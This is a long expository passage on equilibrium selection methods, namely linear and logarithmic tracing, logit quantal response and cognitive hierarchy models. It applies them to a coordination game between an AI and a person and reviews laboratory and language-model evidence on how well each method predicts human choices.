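*Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* (Dong and Zhang, 2026) studies a related path that has no prior in its payoffs. Its results cover pure coordination games, in which players get something only if they all choose the same action. Each player maximizes w times their expected payoff plus the sum of the logarithms of their own action probabilities. At w = 0 payoffs don't matter, so everyone chooses each action with equal probability. The path then follows the equilibrium as w grows without limit.

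They proved that, with two players and any number of actions, the path leads to the outcome with the largest sum of the square roots of the two payoffs, if there is no tie. In the project game, the sum is √10 + √1 ≈ 4.16 for A and √4 + √4 = 4 for B, so the path leads to A.

The proof works by comparing the heights of two curves. Let u be w times the probability that both players choose a given format. At every equilibrium on the path, the following two expressions must be equal, each with its own format's u:

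- for A, u / ((1 + 10u)(1 + u))
- for B, u / ((1 + 4u)(1 + 4u))

Each expression rises from zero to a peak and then falls. The peak is 1/(√10 + √1)² = 0.058 for A and 1/(√4 + √4)² = 0.0625 for B. Along the path, both expressions rise together until A's reaches its peak. Since they can't rise any further together, both then fall, A's because its u keeps growing and B's because its u shrinks. In the limit, both players choose A.

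With three players, the lowest peak still determines the result, but the sum of the payoffs' square roots no longer does. In Dong and Zhang's counterexample, one outcome has payoffs of 16, 1 and 1, and the other gives each player 4.41. The square roots add up to 6 for the first outcome and 6.3 for the second, which favors the second. But the first has the lower peak, 0.03340 compared with 0.03359, so the path leads to the first.

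In the project game, the square-root rule disagrees with risk dominance. It also disagrees with Harsanyi's procedure started from an even prior, although both seem to begin by treating the formats equally. The even prior is a belief, and the players respond to it with definite choices, so the AI starts with A and the person with B. On Dong and Zhang's path, the players start by choosing at random, and the size of their payoffs affects how fast they stop doing so.

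A designer can exploit that sensitivity. Rescaling the AI's scores from 10 and 4 to 7 and 2.8 preserves its preferences, but the sums become 3.65 for A and 3.67 for B, so the path leads to B. Doubling the original scores strengthens A. Under linear tracing, however, as under the product test, rescaling one player's payoffs does not affect the result as long as the prior stays the same. Dong and Zhang's rule does not apply to the paths built from logit responses, although they also start from random play.

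### Who sets the prior

Harsanyi acknowledged in 1975 that the result depends heavily on the prior. Liu (2011), in *Robust Equilibria under Linear Tracing Procedure*, defines an equilibrium's source set as the set of priors that lead to it, and proves that every equilibrium belongs to its own source set. Anyone who can choose the prior can therefore obtain any equilibrium by using that equilibrium as the prior.

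The prior in the project game has two parts: a, the probability that the AI chooses A, and b, the probability that the person does. If every pair of values is equally likely, about 34 percent of priors lead to A and 66 percent to B. When the path starts with the AI on A and the person on B, it ends at A if 10a + 7b is above 10. If b is 1/2, the AI's designer only has to raise a above 65 percent to get the higher score. If everyone is certain that the AI will use A, the path ends at A as long as b is above 3/28, or about 11 percent. People also have some control. If a is below 30 percent, no value of b leads to A, and if a is 1/2, people only have to keep b below 71 percent to prevent A.

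Harsanyi (1966), in *A General Theory of Rational Behavior in Game Situations*, had already argued that a theory of games needs postulates about rational expectations as well as rational behavior. Such postulates could justify choosing one prior over another. In the tracing procedure, all players compute the same prior from the game's basic parameters by the same method. Nobody controls the prior directly, although anyone who can change the payoffs can change it indirectly. The players must also ignore everything else they know about each other, so an AI that has watched a person choose A in nine projects out of ten would still have to start from a 1/5 chance of A.

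Most designers would rather estimate the prior from data. If the data come from the same people and the same AI, tracing tends to preserve whatever convention they already have. When everybody has been using B, the prior is B and the path never leaves it. This makes the AI predictable but gives the earliest users lasting influence. Data from elsewhere can introduce a convention that nobody in the current setting chose. For example, an AI that learns from another company's records will arrive at A if 60 percent of the people and machines there used A, but at B if only 55 percent did.

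A language model can also supply the first guess. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, instructed GPT-4o to reason at various levels of strategic depth and chose the mixture of instructions that best matched people's choices in a small set of existing games. They then tested this mixture with 4,500 human players on 1,500 new games drawn from a population of 883,320. In the average game, the model gave the players' actual choices 1.54 times the probability that it gave them without the instructions. The method predicts how people play at first, which a prior is meant to describe. But because the instructions have a large effect, whoever writes the prompt influences the prior, even if the model's weights and the procedure are fixed.

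Even with better data, the AI and the person may not share a prior. Suppose the AI traces from p = 0.6 and the person from p = 0.5. The AI concludes that both will use A, the person concludes that both will use B, and both get nothing. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, raises a similar concern about AI systems built by different developers. Even if the developers agree on which outcomes are best, their systems can fail to coordinate because they rely on different equilibria or priors. Publishing the AI's prior helps only if people adopt it as their own.

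Liu suggests using a set of priors when players aren't confident enough to settle on one, and rating each equilibrium by how well it holds up under the least favorable prior in the set. A simpler check is whether all plausible priors lead to the same equilibrium. If the designer of the project AI believes that p is between 0.45 and 0.55, every value in that range leads to B, so the exact estimate doesn't matter. If the range is 0.55 to 0.65, it includes the threshold at 10/17, so the exact estimate determines who gets the better format.

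## Quantal response continuation, which moves from random play to one equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, used the logit response to build a path that starts from random play and so doesn't need a prior. In their quantal response equilibrium (QRE), every player chooses noisily but knows exactly how noisily the others choose. In the logit version, each player's choice probabilities are the logit response to the others' actual choice probabilities.

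In the project game, let x be the probability that the AI chooses A and y the probability that the person does. A is worth 10y to the AI and B is worth 4(1 − y), a difference of 14y − 4. For the person, the difference is x − 4(1 − x) = 5x − 4. With two actions, the logit rule reduces to the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), so a QRE solves

x = σ(λ(14y − 4))

y = σ(λ(5x − 4))

At λ = 0, the only solution is for both players to choose at random. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that QREs approach ordinary equilibria as λ grows without limit. They also proved that in almost every game, one connected curve of QREs leads from random play to a single equilibrium. This curve is the principal branch, and the method selects the equilibrium at its end.

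One can think of the branch as players learning to judge their payoffs more accurately. Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, supports this reading by noting that λ estimated from laboratory play usually rises as people gain experience with a game. The same continuation appears in a proposal for a robot that maximizes human power.

### The branch in the project game

The table gives points on the principal branch, with probabilities in percent.

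| λ | AI chooses A | Person chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 62 | 45 |
| 0.4 | 73 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 53 |
| 0.6 | 93 | 60 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 73 |
| 3 | 100 | 95 |

The players first move in opposite directions because their best responses to random play differ. The outcome depends on whether the AI's probability of choosing A rises above 4/5, where the person starts to prefer A, before the person's probability of choosing A falls below 2/7, where the AI starts to prefer B. The AI reaches 4/5 at λ = 0.46, when the person is at 50 percent, still above 2/7. From then on both players move toward A, and the branch ends there.

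Designers often face one of the exceptions to "almost every game", a choice between two equally good conventions, such as driving on the left or on the right. If both formats gave each player a payoff of 1, random play would be a QRE at every λ. At λ = 2 the curve would split into branches that lead to A, to B and to continued random play, so the method wouldn't select either format.

### Following the curve around folds

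A program can follow the branch by alternating between a prediction and a correction. At λ = 0 in the project game, x rises by 0.75 per unit of λ and y falls by 0.375. Moving along this tangent to λ = 0.1 gives the prediction (0.575, 0.463). Newton's method repeatedly improves this prediction to reach the true solution, (0.564, 0.471). The program then calculates the tangent at the new point and takes another step.

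Like the tracing procedure's path, the curve can fold back, and a program that only ever increases λ would lose it there. *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (Turocy, 2005) showed how to follow such curves efficiently. The method treats λ as one more coordinate and measures its steps along the curve, so it can go around a fold. Gambit, a free software package for game theory, uses this method. Its first step has a default length of 0.03, and each later step may be at most 10 percent longer or shorter than the one before. Gambit stops when no player could gain more than a hundred-millionth of the game's payoff range by switching strategies. In a sample run in its documentation, λ passes one million before the program stops.

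Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, note that following the branch to its end can be slow because it means computing an equilibrium. They still consider the method practical for most games used in experiments. Most of the computing time is spent calculating how each strategy's expected payoff changes with the use of every other strategy.

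### How a small change can make behavior jump

Most games with several equilibria also have QREs that are not on the principal branch. In the project game, these appear at λ = 0.586. Below that value the game has only one QRE, so enough noise removes the selection problem. Above it the game has three, and the two new ones lie on a separate curve that connects B to the mixed equilibrium and folds at about x = 0.38, y = 0.23.

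Suppose the AI and the person have settled near B, and λ then falls slowly for both because their information about the payoffs gets worse. At λ = 0.59, in the QRE nearest B, the AI chooses A 33 percent of the time and the person 20 percent. At λ = 0.58, that QRE no longer exists. In the only remaining QRE, the AI chooses A 92 percent of the time and the person 59 percent. If λ then returns to 0.59, they stay near A, because the QRE they moved to also exists at that value.

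*Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics* (Harré, Harris and McCallum, 2019) relates such jumps to catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden changes produced by smooth changes in a system's parameters. An AI that follows the principal branch from the start avoids this jump, because that branch has no fold in the project game. But an AI that saves computing time by searching for a QRE near its current behavior can make the jump after a tiny revision to its estimate of λ.

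The designer must also decide where on the branch to stop, because a QRE at a realistic λ can look quite different from the equilibrium at the end. Zhang studied a game in which the first player can pay 1 to give the second player 2. If the first player doesn't give, the second can pay 1 to fine them 4. On the principal branch, the first player gives about 70 percent of the time at intermediate values of λ, but the branch ends with no giving and no fines.

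### Assumed rationality as a hidden selector

The rationality parameter is measured in units of inverse payoff, as Bland and Turocy emphasize. Tripling the person's payoffs is therefore the same as assuming that the person responds to the original payoffs with three times the λ. Either way, the person's equation becomes

y = σ(λ(15x − 12))

Against random play, the person now gains 4.5 by choosing B, while the AI gains 3 by choosing A. At λ = 0.2, the person's probability of choosing A has fallen to 29 percent, and the AI's has returned to about 50 percent. Just after that, the person's probability falls below 2/7 and the AI begins to prefer B. At λ = 0.5, the AI chooses A 12 percent of the time and the person less than 1 percent, and the branch ends with both choosing B. The person's preferences and the equilibria are the same as before.

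The switch happens when the person's payoffs are multiplied by about 1.405. At λ = 1, a multiplier of 1.40 puts the AI's probability of A at 99.9 percent, and a multiplier of 1.41 puts it at 1.9 percent. Nobody can measure a person's rationality relative to an AI's that precisely. The principal branch is also harder to trace near the threshold, because it almost touches the other curve and a program that takes long steps may jump to that curve. At a multiplier of 1.406, the principal branch has a small fold, where λ rises to 0.4322, falls to 0.4312 and then rises again.

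Rescaling the AI's scores has a similar effect. Dividing them by 1.41 sends the branch to B, and multiplying them makes A harder to dislodge. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, note this dependence on payoff scale and think it makes sense if people play differently when the stakes are larger. That reasoning applies to the person in the project game, who may well take more care over 12 points than over 4, but not to the AI's scores, because a programmer chose their units.

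Many designers would model the person as noisy and the AI as an error-free optimizer. In the project game, that assumption alone decides which equilibrium the branch reaches. The AI responds to a random person by choosing A. The person's probability of choosing A then rises steadily from 50 percent, so the AI never has a reason to switch, and the branch ends at A however large the person's payoffs are. If the person were error-free and the AI noisy, the branch would end at B.

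The person's λ is usually estimated from data, and the estimate depends on the method. A common shortcut is to calculate each action's expected payoff from observed behavior, treat those payoffs as fixed, and find the λ that best fits the choices. Bland and Turocy tested this shortcut on simulated auctions. In one version with a true λ of 16, its median estimate was 12.9, while the full method's was 16.1. In other games, the shortcut's estimate can be too high or too low. If the person's true λ is 1.5 times the AI's, the correct branch leads to B. But an estimate that is a fifth too low reduces the ratio to 1.2, and the AI follows the branch to A.

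People can exploit this sensitivity. A person who always takes the better-paying option while the system is collecting data will appear more rational, which moves the branch toward the format they prefer. Someone who answers carelessly loses influence over the choice.

### Which equilibrium the branch selects

In games with two players, two actions and two strict equilibria, the principal branch does not always lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium, as Zhang and Hofbauer (2016) showed in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*. In the project game, for example, B is risk-dominant but the branch leads to A. Turocy's 2005 paper had stated that the branch leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium, and Wright and Leyton-Brown repeated the claim for this class of games. The claim does hold for symmetric games of this size, such as the stag hunt, where the branch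 leads to hare.

Zhang traces the mistake to a proof that used a stronger condition than risk dominance, that the same action is both players' better response to random play. Under that condition, the branch leads to that action at any payoff scale. In the project game, the players' better responses to random play differ, so where the branch leads depends on the payoff scale.

Zhang also derived a more general test, which one can state in terms of the losses from the product test. If one equilibrium has both the larger product of losses and the larger sum of losses, the branch leads to it. This holds for a broad class of noise distributions, as long as both players have the same one. In the project game the two comparisons disagree:

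| | Product of losses, A against B | Sum of losses, A against B |
|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 10 against 16 | 11 against 8 |
| Person's payoffs doubled | 20 against 32 | 12 against 12 |
| Person's payoffs tripled | 30 against 48 | 13 against 16 |

With the person's payoffs tripled, both comparisons favor B, so the switch to B doesn't depend on the logit formula. With the original payoffs, the test is inconclusive. Rescaling the payoffs can't make the test guarantee A, because it never changes which product is larger.

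When the test is inconclusive, an approximation usually gives the answer. It divides the difference between each player's two losses by the square root of their sum, then selects the format that is the better response to random play for the player with the larger result. The AI's result is (10 − 4)/√14 = 1.60 and the person's is (4 − 1)/√5 = 1.34, so the approximation selects A. It places the switch to B at a multiplier of 1.43, close to the 1.405 for logit responses. Dong and Zhang's square-root rule, which is exact for the logarithmic path, gives 1.35. Zhang compared the approximation with computed results for six kinds of noise, including normal and uniform, and found that it worked well for all six.

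Larger games are less predictable. Zhang (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in normal form games*, extended the continuation to games of any size and to any smooth noise in which better options are more likely and inferior ones disappear as the noise vanishes. A unique branch still exists in almost every game, but there is no simple formula for where it ends. The thesis gives an example in which both players have the same three options and the following payoffs:

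| | Other chooses 1 | Other chooses 2 | Other chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Option 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Option 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The logit branch ends at option 2, even though option 1 is the best response whenever the other player is at least 50 percent likely to choose it, which is a stronger property than risk dominance. Option 3 is the best response to random play, so it becomes more common as λ starts to rise, and this favors option 2 over option 1. Once option 1 is rare, the choice is between options 2 and 3, and option 2 risk-dominates option 3.

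### Duplicate and dominated options

The logit formula gives every listed option a share of the noise. Suppose the person's software offers two menu entries that both save the work in format B. The payoffs haven't changed, but the person now has three options, and the probability of A becomes

y = σ(λ(5x − 4) − ln 2)

Random play now means choosing A one third of the time instead of half, which is already close to the 2/7 threshold. At λ = 0.5, the AI chooses A 22 percent of the time and the person 10 percent, and the branch ends at B. A duplicate of A has the opposite effect. If the person's payoffs are tripled, listing A twice on the menu returns the branch to A.

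The duplicate acts like a bonus of (ln 2)/λ on the payoff from B. This bonus vanishes as λ grows, so a duplicate makes no difference to a nearly perfect optimizer whose expectations are already settled. But the bonus is largest at the start of the branch, where the players' expectations are still forming, and by the time it has faded, both prefer B.

If the AI makes no errors, it takes more entries for B to make the branch end at B. With two entries for B, the person starts by choosing A with probability 1/3, which is still above 2/7, so the AI chooses A and the branch ends at A. With three entries, the starting probability is 1/4, which is below 2/7, and the branch ends at B.

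Zhang proved a stronger result for symmetric two-player games. Adding a single strictly dominated option with suitable payoffs can make the branch lead to any strict equilibrium in which both players choose the same option. In one example, option 1 pays 5 against itself and 2 against option 2, while option 2 pays 4 against itself and 1 against option 1. The branch leads to both players choosing option 1. Zhang then adds a third option that always pays less than option 2. Against this new option, option 2 earns 7 and option 1 earns nothing. Random players choose the new option a third of the time, so option 2 does best at the start, and the branch now ends with both players choosing option 2 and neither using the third option.

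Sensitivity to the list of options isn't necessarily a defect in a model of people. Zhang cites experiments in which dominated options affected which equilibrium people reached, even though those options were never part of the outcome. But the list in an AI's human model is often a by-product of programming. Someone has to decide whether saving a file locally and saving it to a server are one action or two, and whether to include actions that no sensible user would take. A designer could merge duplicates before applying the formula, but would need a standard for when two options count as the same. An auditor who would examine a change to the AI's objective is unlikely to pay attention to an extra entry in a list of human actions.

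### How much depends on the form of the noise

General QRE is much more flexible than logit QRE. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that, in any finite game, any behavior that gives every action positive probability is a QRE for some distribution of noise, even if the noise must average zero for every action and be independent across actions.

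Their construction can make near-constant failure in the project game a QRE. Suppose the AI chooses B 99 percent of the time and the person chooses A 90 percent of the time, so the formats clash in about 89 percent of projects. Against this AI, B is worth 3.95 more to the person than A. But if the person misjudges the value of A by +5 with probability 0.9 and by −45 with probability 0.1, A looks better to them 90 percent of the time. Against this person, A is worth 8.6 more to the AI than B. But if the AI misjudges the value of B by +10 with probability 0.99 and by −990 with probability 0.01, it chooses B 99 percent of the time. This is a QRE because both players respond to correct beliefs about each other, with errors that average zero.

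Haile and colleagues argue that a good fit between QRE and behavior in a single game is uninformative unless the researcher has restricted the noise in advance, not that QRE is wrong. The usual logit assumption is a strong restriction in many games, because it confines behavior to a few curves. It rules out the clash above, since a logit player never chooses the worse-paying of two options more than half the time. An AI designer's predictions therefore come largely from the assumed noise. A designer who can adjust that noise freely for each player and action can justify almost any forecast of human behavior.

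Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, look for restrictions that are easier to defend than a specific formula. They require better-paying actions to be more likely, and an action to become more likely when its own payoff rises. They also require that only payoff differences matter, that relabeling actions changes nothing, and that players with the same number of actions respond identically to payoffs. In games where each player has two actions, the player with more at stake must then behave less randomly. The project game's branch satisfies this at λ = 0.5. The AI has 3.4 points at stake there and chooses A 85 percent of the time, while the person has 0.2 at stake and chooses A 53 percent of the time. For two-player, two-action coordination games, the axioms lead to essentially the same selection result as Zhang and Hofbauer's.

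Requiring players to respond in the same way is reasonable in a laboratory, where experimenters assign people to roles at random. Friedman and Mauersberger justify the requirement by assuming that all players come from the same population, and they also analyze a version in which some players are noisier than others. An AI and its user do not come from the same population. In the project game, the ratio between the two players' noise determines whether the branch ends at A or B, so without the requirement the axioms no longer determine which format the AI will use.

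## How well the selection rules predict what people do

An AI could model people by assuming that they will play the equilibrium a selection rule picks. Economists have been testing such assumptions in the laboratory since about 1990, usually by paying volunteers according to how well they do in games with several equilibria.

Most of these games are symmetric. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the product test, Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure and the logit branch all select the same equilibrium. The experiments can therefore show whether people play that equilibrium, but not which rule to trust in a game like the project game, where the rules select different equilibria.

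### Effort in large groups

van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested a relative of the stag hunt with many players. Each of 14 to 16 students chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and after each round the group learned its lowest effort. A student's payoff in dollars was

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

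Every effort level is an equilibrium if the whole group chooses it. Everyone earns $1.30 if all choose 7 and $0.70 if all choose 1, but a student who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 earns only $0.10.

Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory predicts an effort of 7, the highest possible, because it puts payoff dominance first. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that the students' first choices varied widely, but that within ten rounds 72 percent of them had reached the lowest effort.

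Group size helps explain this. Raising effort by one step costs 10 cents and brings in 20 cents if everyone else goes at least as high, so it pays on average only if the chance of that is above one half. A single partner only has to be more likely than not to go that high, but with 14 partners who choose independently, each has to be at least 95 percent likely to. Crawford notes that most people seem willing to risk the highest effort with a few partners but not with many. The global-game version of risk dominance, unlike payoff dominance, depends on group size, and it selects the lowest effort for a group of 15.

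Some groups then played a version in which effort cost nothing, and 84 percent chose 7 immediately and 96 percent by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84 percent were choosing the lowest effort within five rounds. An AI that used the latest data as the prior for the tracing procedure would have wrongly predicted that people would keep choosing 7. If each of 14 others chooses 7 with probability 0.96, all of them do so with probability 0.56, so 7 is the best response and the tracing path stays there. People evidently didn't expect others to keep choosing 7 after the payoffs changed.

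### The size of the basin of attraction

Pairs of players can also miss the best outcome. Russell Cooper and three colleagues showed this in 1990 and 1992 with games that had two or three actions per player. In their 1992 stag hunt, hunting stag was worthwhile only if a player was at least 80 percent sure that the partner would hunt stag too. Players who couldn't communicate chose hare in the overwhelming majority of cases.

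Those results suggested that people follow risk dominance. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, reexamined the question with data on 970 people from eight earlier stag-hunt experiments. They measured stag's basin of attraction as the highest probability of the partner choosing hare at which stag is still the better choice. Stag is risk-dominant if this number is above one half. In the two treatments where stag was risk-dominant, most people chose it in the eighth round. In the treatments where hare was risk-dominant, the share choosing stag in that round ranged from 0 to 90 percent.

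Dal Bó and colleagues then ran a new experiment in which people played 16 stag hunts at once for 15 rounds, with a different partner each round. Two stag hunters earned 90 points each and two hare hunters 60 each. The payoffs when the choices differed varied from game to game. These are the results for half of the games:

| Size of stag's basin | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
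| 0.09 | 40% | 9% |
| 0.20 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.38 | 47% | 20% |
| 0.47 | 43% | 19% |
| 0.53 | 59% | 40% |
| 0.57 | 63% | 57% |
| 0.60 | 74% | 80% |
| 0.76 | 84% | 97% |

The risk-dominant action was the majority choice in 13 of the 16 games in the first round and in 14 in the last. That is a respectable record for a rule with no adjustable parameters, but an AI that has to match one particular person needs more than the majority choice. In the game with a basin of 0.57, an AI that relied on risk dominance would have hunted the stag alone about four times in ten. The size of the basin is more informative than the yes-or-no test of risk dominance, but half the players still chose stag in the game with a basin of 0.20. That game had the least at stake, with a loss of 5 points for leaving a stag hunt and 20 for hunting the stag alone, so the result fits the quantal-response idea that people make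 more mistakes when mistakes lose them fewer points.

Dislike of risk does not seem to explain why people avoid the stag. The experimenters paid some participants in chances of winning a fixed prize, which should make them indifferent to risk in points. By the last round, these participants chose no differently from the others.

The setting and the group's history also affect choices, and they are harder for an AI to deal with because they don't appear in the payoffs. In the game with a basin of 0.38, only 20 percent of people chose stag in the last round when it was one of 16 games on the screen. When it was the only game people played, the share choosing stag rose with experience to a high level, even though hare was risk-dominant. The group's history mattered in the game with a basin of 0.57, where the share choosing stag rose above 90 percent in one session but fell below 20 percent in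 another. A rule based only on payoffs must make the same prediction for both sessions.

### First encounters with an unfamiliar game

Equilibrium predicts people's choices less well when they haven't played a game before. Wright and Leyton-Brown tested several models on 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games from ten studies, fitting each model on some games and scoring it on others. In 82 percent of the games, at least one person took an action that no equilibrium uses, so the tests allowed for random mistakes. The tests also used whichever equilibrium best fitted the test data, which no selection rule could improve on. Equilibrium still predicted significantly worse than the best behavioral model on the combined data and on six of the ten studies, so better selection would not have closed the gap.

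The models that did better assume that people think only a few steps ahead. In a level-k model, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, and a level-2 player the best response to level 1. In a cognitive hierarchy model, players at each level respond to a mixture of all the lower levels. Players' levels usually follow a Poisson distribution, whose mean τ is the average number of steps people think ahead. The best model overall, quantal level-k, combines a few steps of reasoning with logit responses. QRE computed on the principal branch beat the simpler level-k and cognitive hierarchy models in some studies, but lost to them in others and on the combined data.

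Manning and Horton provide the most direct test of Harsanyi and Selten's theory on unfamiliar games. In each game, two players pick a whole number from a range and earn points based on their own number, plus a possible bonus that depends on both numbers. For instance, players choose from 5 to 14, earn their number minus two, and each get 10 more points if their numbers differ by exactly 6. Manning and Horton created the games by varying the range, the scoring, the size of the bonus, the condition for the bonus and the required gap, then drew 1,500 games at random. After exclusions, they had choices from 4,249 people, about three per game.

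To get the Harsanyi–Selten prediction, the researchers computed every equilibrium of each game. One game had 10,051 symmetric equilibria. They then discarded equilibria by payoff dominance, symmetry and risk dominance, and used tracing to break any remaining ties. This produced a single prediction for 1,487 of the games, 467 of which had only one symmetric equilibrium. Because many equilibria assign zero probability to most actions, the researchers assumed that players choose at random 20 percent of the time.

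They report how much more probability their specially instructed GPT-4o agents gave to people's actual choices than each alternative did. Dividing those ratios by one another puts all the methods on one scale, on which guessing uniformly scores 1:

| Method | Probability given to people's choices, relative to uniform guessing |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o instructed to reason at various depths | 1.22 |
| Uniform guessing | 1 |
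| Harsanyi–Selten equilibrium | 0.88 |
| Cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o without instructions | 0.79 |

An AI that used Harsanyi and Selten's theory as its human model would thus have done worse than one that guessed uniformly, because the theory's predictions are overconfident. In 59 percent of the games, the theory names a single number. If there are ten numbers to choose from, the 20 percent allowance for random play gives each of the others a probability of 2 percent, a fifth of what uniform guessing gives them. The average score heavily penalizes assigning such a low probability to the number a person chooses. The theory was more competitive in game-by-game comparisons, where it predicted better than the instructed agents in nearly four games out of ten.

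The cognitive hierarchy model may have scored poorly partly because τ was set to 1.5. That value comes from the paper that introduced the model, but Wright and Leyton-Brown estimate that τ lies between 0.51 and 0.59. Lowering τ from 1.5 to 0.55 raises the share of people the model assumes choose at random from 22 to 58 percent, which would probably have fit these games better, since uniform guessing predicted them so well.

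### Language models and simulated people

The instructed agents' lead suggests that a language model could replace a theory, but the result depends heavily on the instructions. Manning and Horton chose theirs using data from a game in which players request between 11 and 20 shekels and get a bonus of 20 for requesting exactly one less than the other player. They also tried instructions unrelated to strategic reasoning. When they told each copy of the model to imitate a historical figure, the best mixture was 89 percent Julius Caesar and fitted the data little better than using no instructions. Telling each copy to pick a fixed number reproduced the human data perfectly, so a designer who checked only those data would have chosen that method, but it failed on variants of the game.

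Language models may also behave quite unlike people when they play for themselves. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) collected 201,600 decisions from six versions of GPT-5 in 12 games that already had human data. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* uses these decisions to compare logit QRE with a new model based on correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions and privately tells each player their part, and nobody can gain by disobeying. The new model allows limited gains from disobeying, called slack. It selects the allowed distribution closest to uniform, so the prediction is unique once the slack is set. In the project game with no slack, it predicts that both players use A about 36 percent of the time, both use B about 27 percent, and they use different formats about 36 percent.

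On the human data, the new model's average error was 57 percent lower than logit QRE's. This isn't strong evidence, because the researchers fitted and scored both models on the same data. In a game with two actions per player, the new model also has four adjustable slacks to fit only three independent outcome frequencies, while logit QRE has one parameter. The human data also don't test equilibrium selection, because each of the 12 games has a single equilibrium.

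For games between language models, the new model's advantage shrank to 3 percent, and both models' errors were more than twenty times as large as they were for people. Logit QRE did better in the paper's results for people against AI, but no person played an AI. Zhao and colleagues multiplied the frequencies of human choices by those of AI choices, which makes the two sides' choices independent, as logit QRE assumes.

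Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) used no human data in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*. Their simulated people follow prospect theory, in which people judge results as gains or losses relative to a reference point and give losses more weight. One of the games resembles the project game. Matching on one option pays the first player 3 and the second 2, matching on the other pays 2 and 3, and a mismatch pays nothing. When the learners remembered the last two rounds, the result depended on who was the first player. With the simulated person in that role, both sides ended up choosing each option about half the time under two of the three ways of setting the reference point. With the AI as first player, they settled on one option.

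The two sides choose simultaneously, and exchanging their roles only swaps the names of the options, so the payoffs can't explain the difference. The order of updates had a similar effect in the project game. In single-round play without memory, a simulated person who knew the payoffs and never gave way always got their preferred option when paired with a learner. When two such people were paired, both held out and got nothing. Waldner and colleagues say they are not trying to predict how people will behave with AI. Their results are best read as a warning about how much the details of a learning program can matter.

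### Modeling beliefs instead of equilibria

The evidence on first encounters supports a more basic objection, that analysis should not start from equilibrium. DiGiovanni raises this objection about bargaining between advanced AI systems in *Taboo "equilibrium"*. Equilibrium requires the players to have accurate expectations of one another, and he argues that bargainers can have a reason to avoid acquiring them. If Bob inspects Alice's commitments before making his own, he is likely to adapt to them, so Alice can gain by demanding more from anyone who looks first. Bob may therefore prefer to commit without looking and risk a conflict.

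The same incentive exists in the project game. A person who reads the AI's announcement that it will use A can only adapt and get 1, but one who commits to B without reading it gets 4 if the AI finds out in time and nothing otherwise. DiGiovanni proposes asking what each party is likely to believe about the other and working out what they would do given those beliefs, instead of searching for a solution to the game.

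Models of limited reasoning appear to remove the selection problem, because each level's choice follows from the levels below it. In a cognitive hierarchy model of the project game, suppose people think of the AI as another such reasoner. Level-0 people choose A half of the time. Level-1 people expect the AI to choose at random, so they choose B. With τ near 0.55, people at higher levels also choose B, because they never think the AI is more than 80 percent likely to choose A. The model therefore predicts that 29 percent of people will choose A, and it has no other solution.

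The AI's choice still depends on the assumed value of τ, though. Its best response is A if more than 2/7 of people choose A, which happens when τ is below 0.56. Wright and Leyton-Brown's range for τ, 0.51 to 0.59, includes values on both sides of 0.56, so an AI with τ set to 0.55 would use A and one with τ set to 0.57 would use B.

The assumption about level 0 matters even more. Random choice is only a convention, and if the software lists A first, people who don't think strategically may take A. If everyone assumes that level-0 players always choose the default, every higher level chooses it too, so whoever sets the default can choose the outcome. Level 0 has the same role as the prior in the tracing procedure. Manning and Horton could not apply a standard level-k model to their 1,500 games because they knew of no reliable way to identify the obvious choice in each one. DiGiovanni accepts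 a similar point about beliefs in general, since a player's past decisions may have involved other partners and lower stakes, and it is unclear how to extrapolate from them.

Limited-reasoning models also describe people who are new to the game, whereas most people who use an AI will deal with it repeatedly. Crawford explains the effort experiments by combining uncertain first guesses with gradual adjustment to what the group does. This process tends to end near an equilibrium, but the early rounds, which include the AI's own choices, influence which one. Suppose the AI starts with an estimate of τ = 0.55 and uses A every time. Most people choose B at first and get nothing. Once they are more than 80 percent sure that the AI will keep using A, their best response is A, and the AI's data then support its choice. If the estimate had been 0.57, the AI would have started with B, which most people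 were already using, and its data would have supported B instead.

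## A robot that maximizes human power

An AI could help people without guessing what they want, by making them able to get whatever they might want. Heitzig and Potham turned this idea into an objective in August 2025 and revised the theory in August 2026. Their robot, which stands for any AI system that acts, gets no reward for completing tasks. It scores each situation by how much power people have in it, where power is the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. Whether a person can attain a goal depends partly on what that person will do, so the robot needs a model of human behavior to compute the score.

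### From goals to bits

A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which the person is in the garden at noon. The robot has no information about which goal a person really has. Its human model predicts how the person would act if they had each possible goal in turn, and this gives a probability v of attaining each one. The person's power, in bits, is

log₂ (sum of v^ζ over all possible goals)

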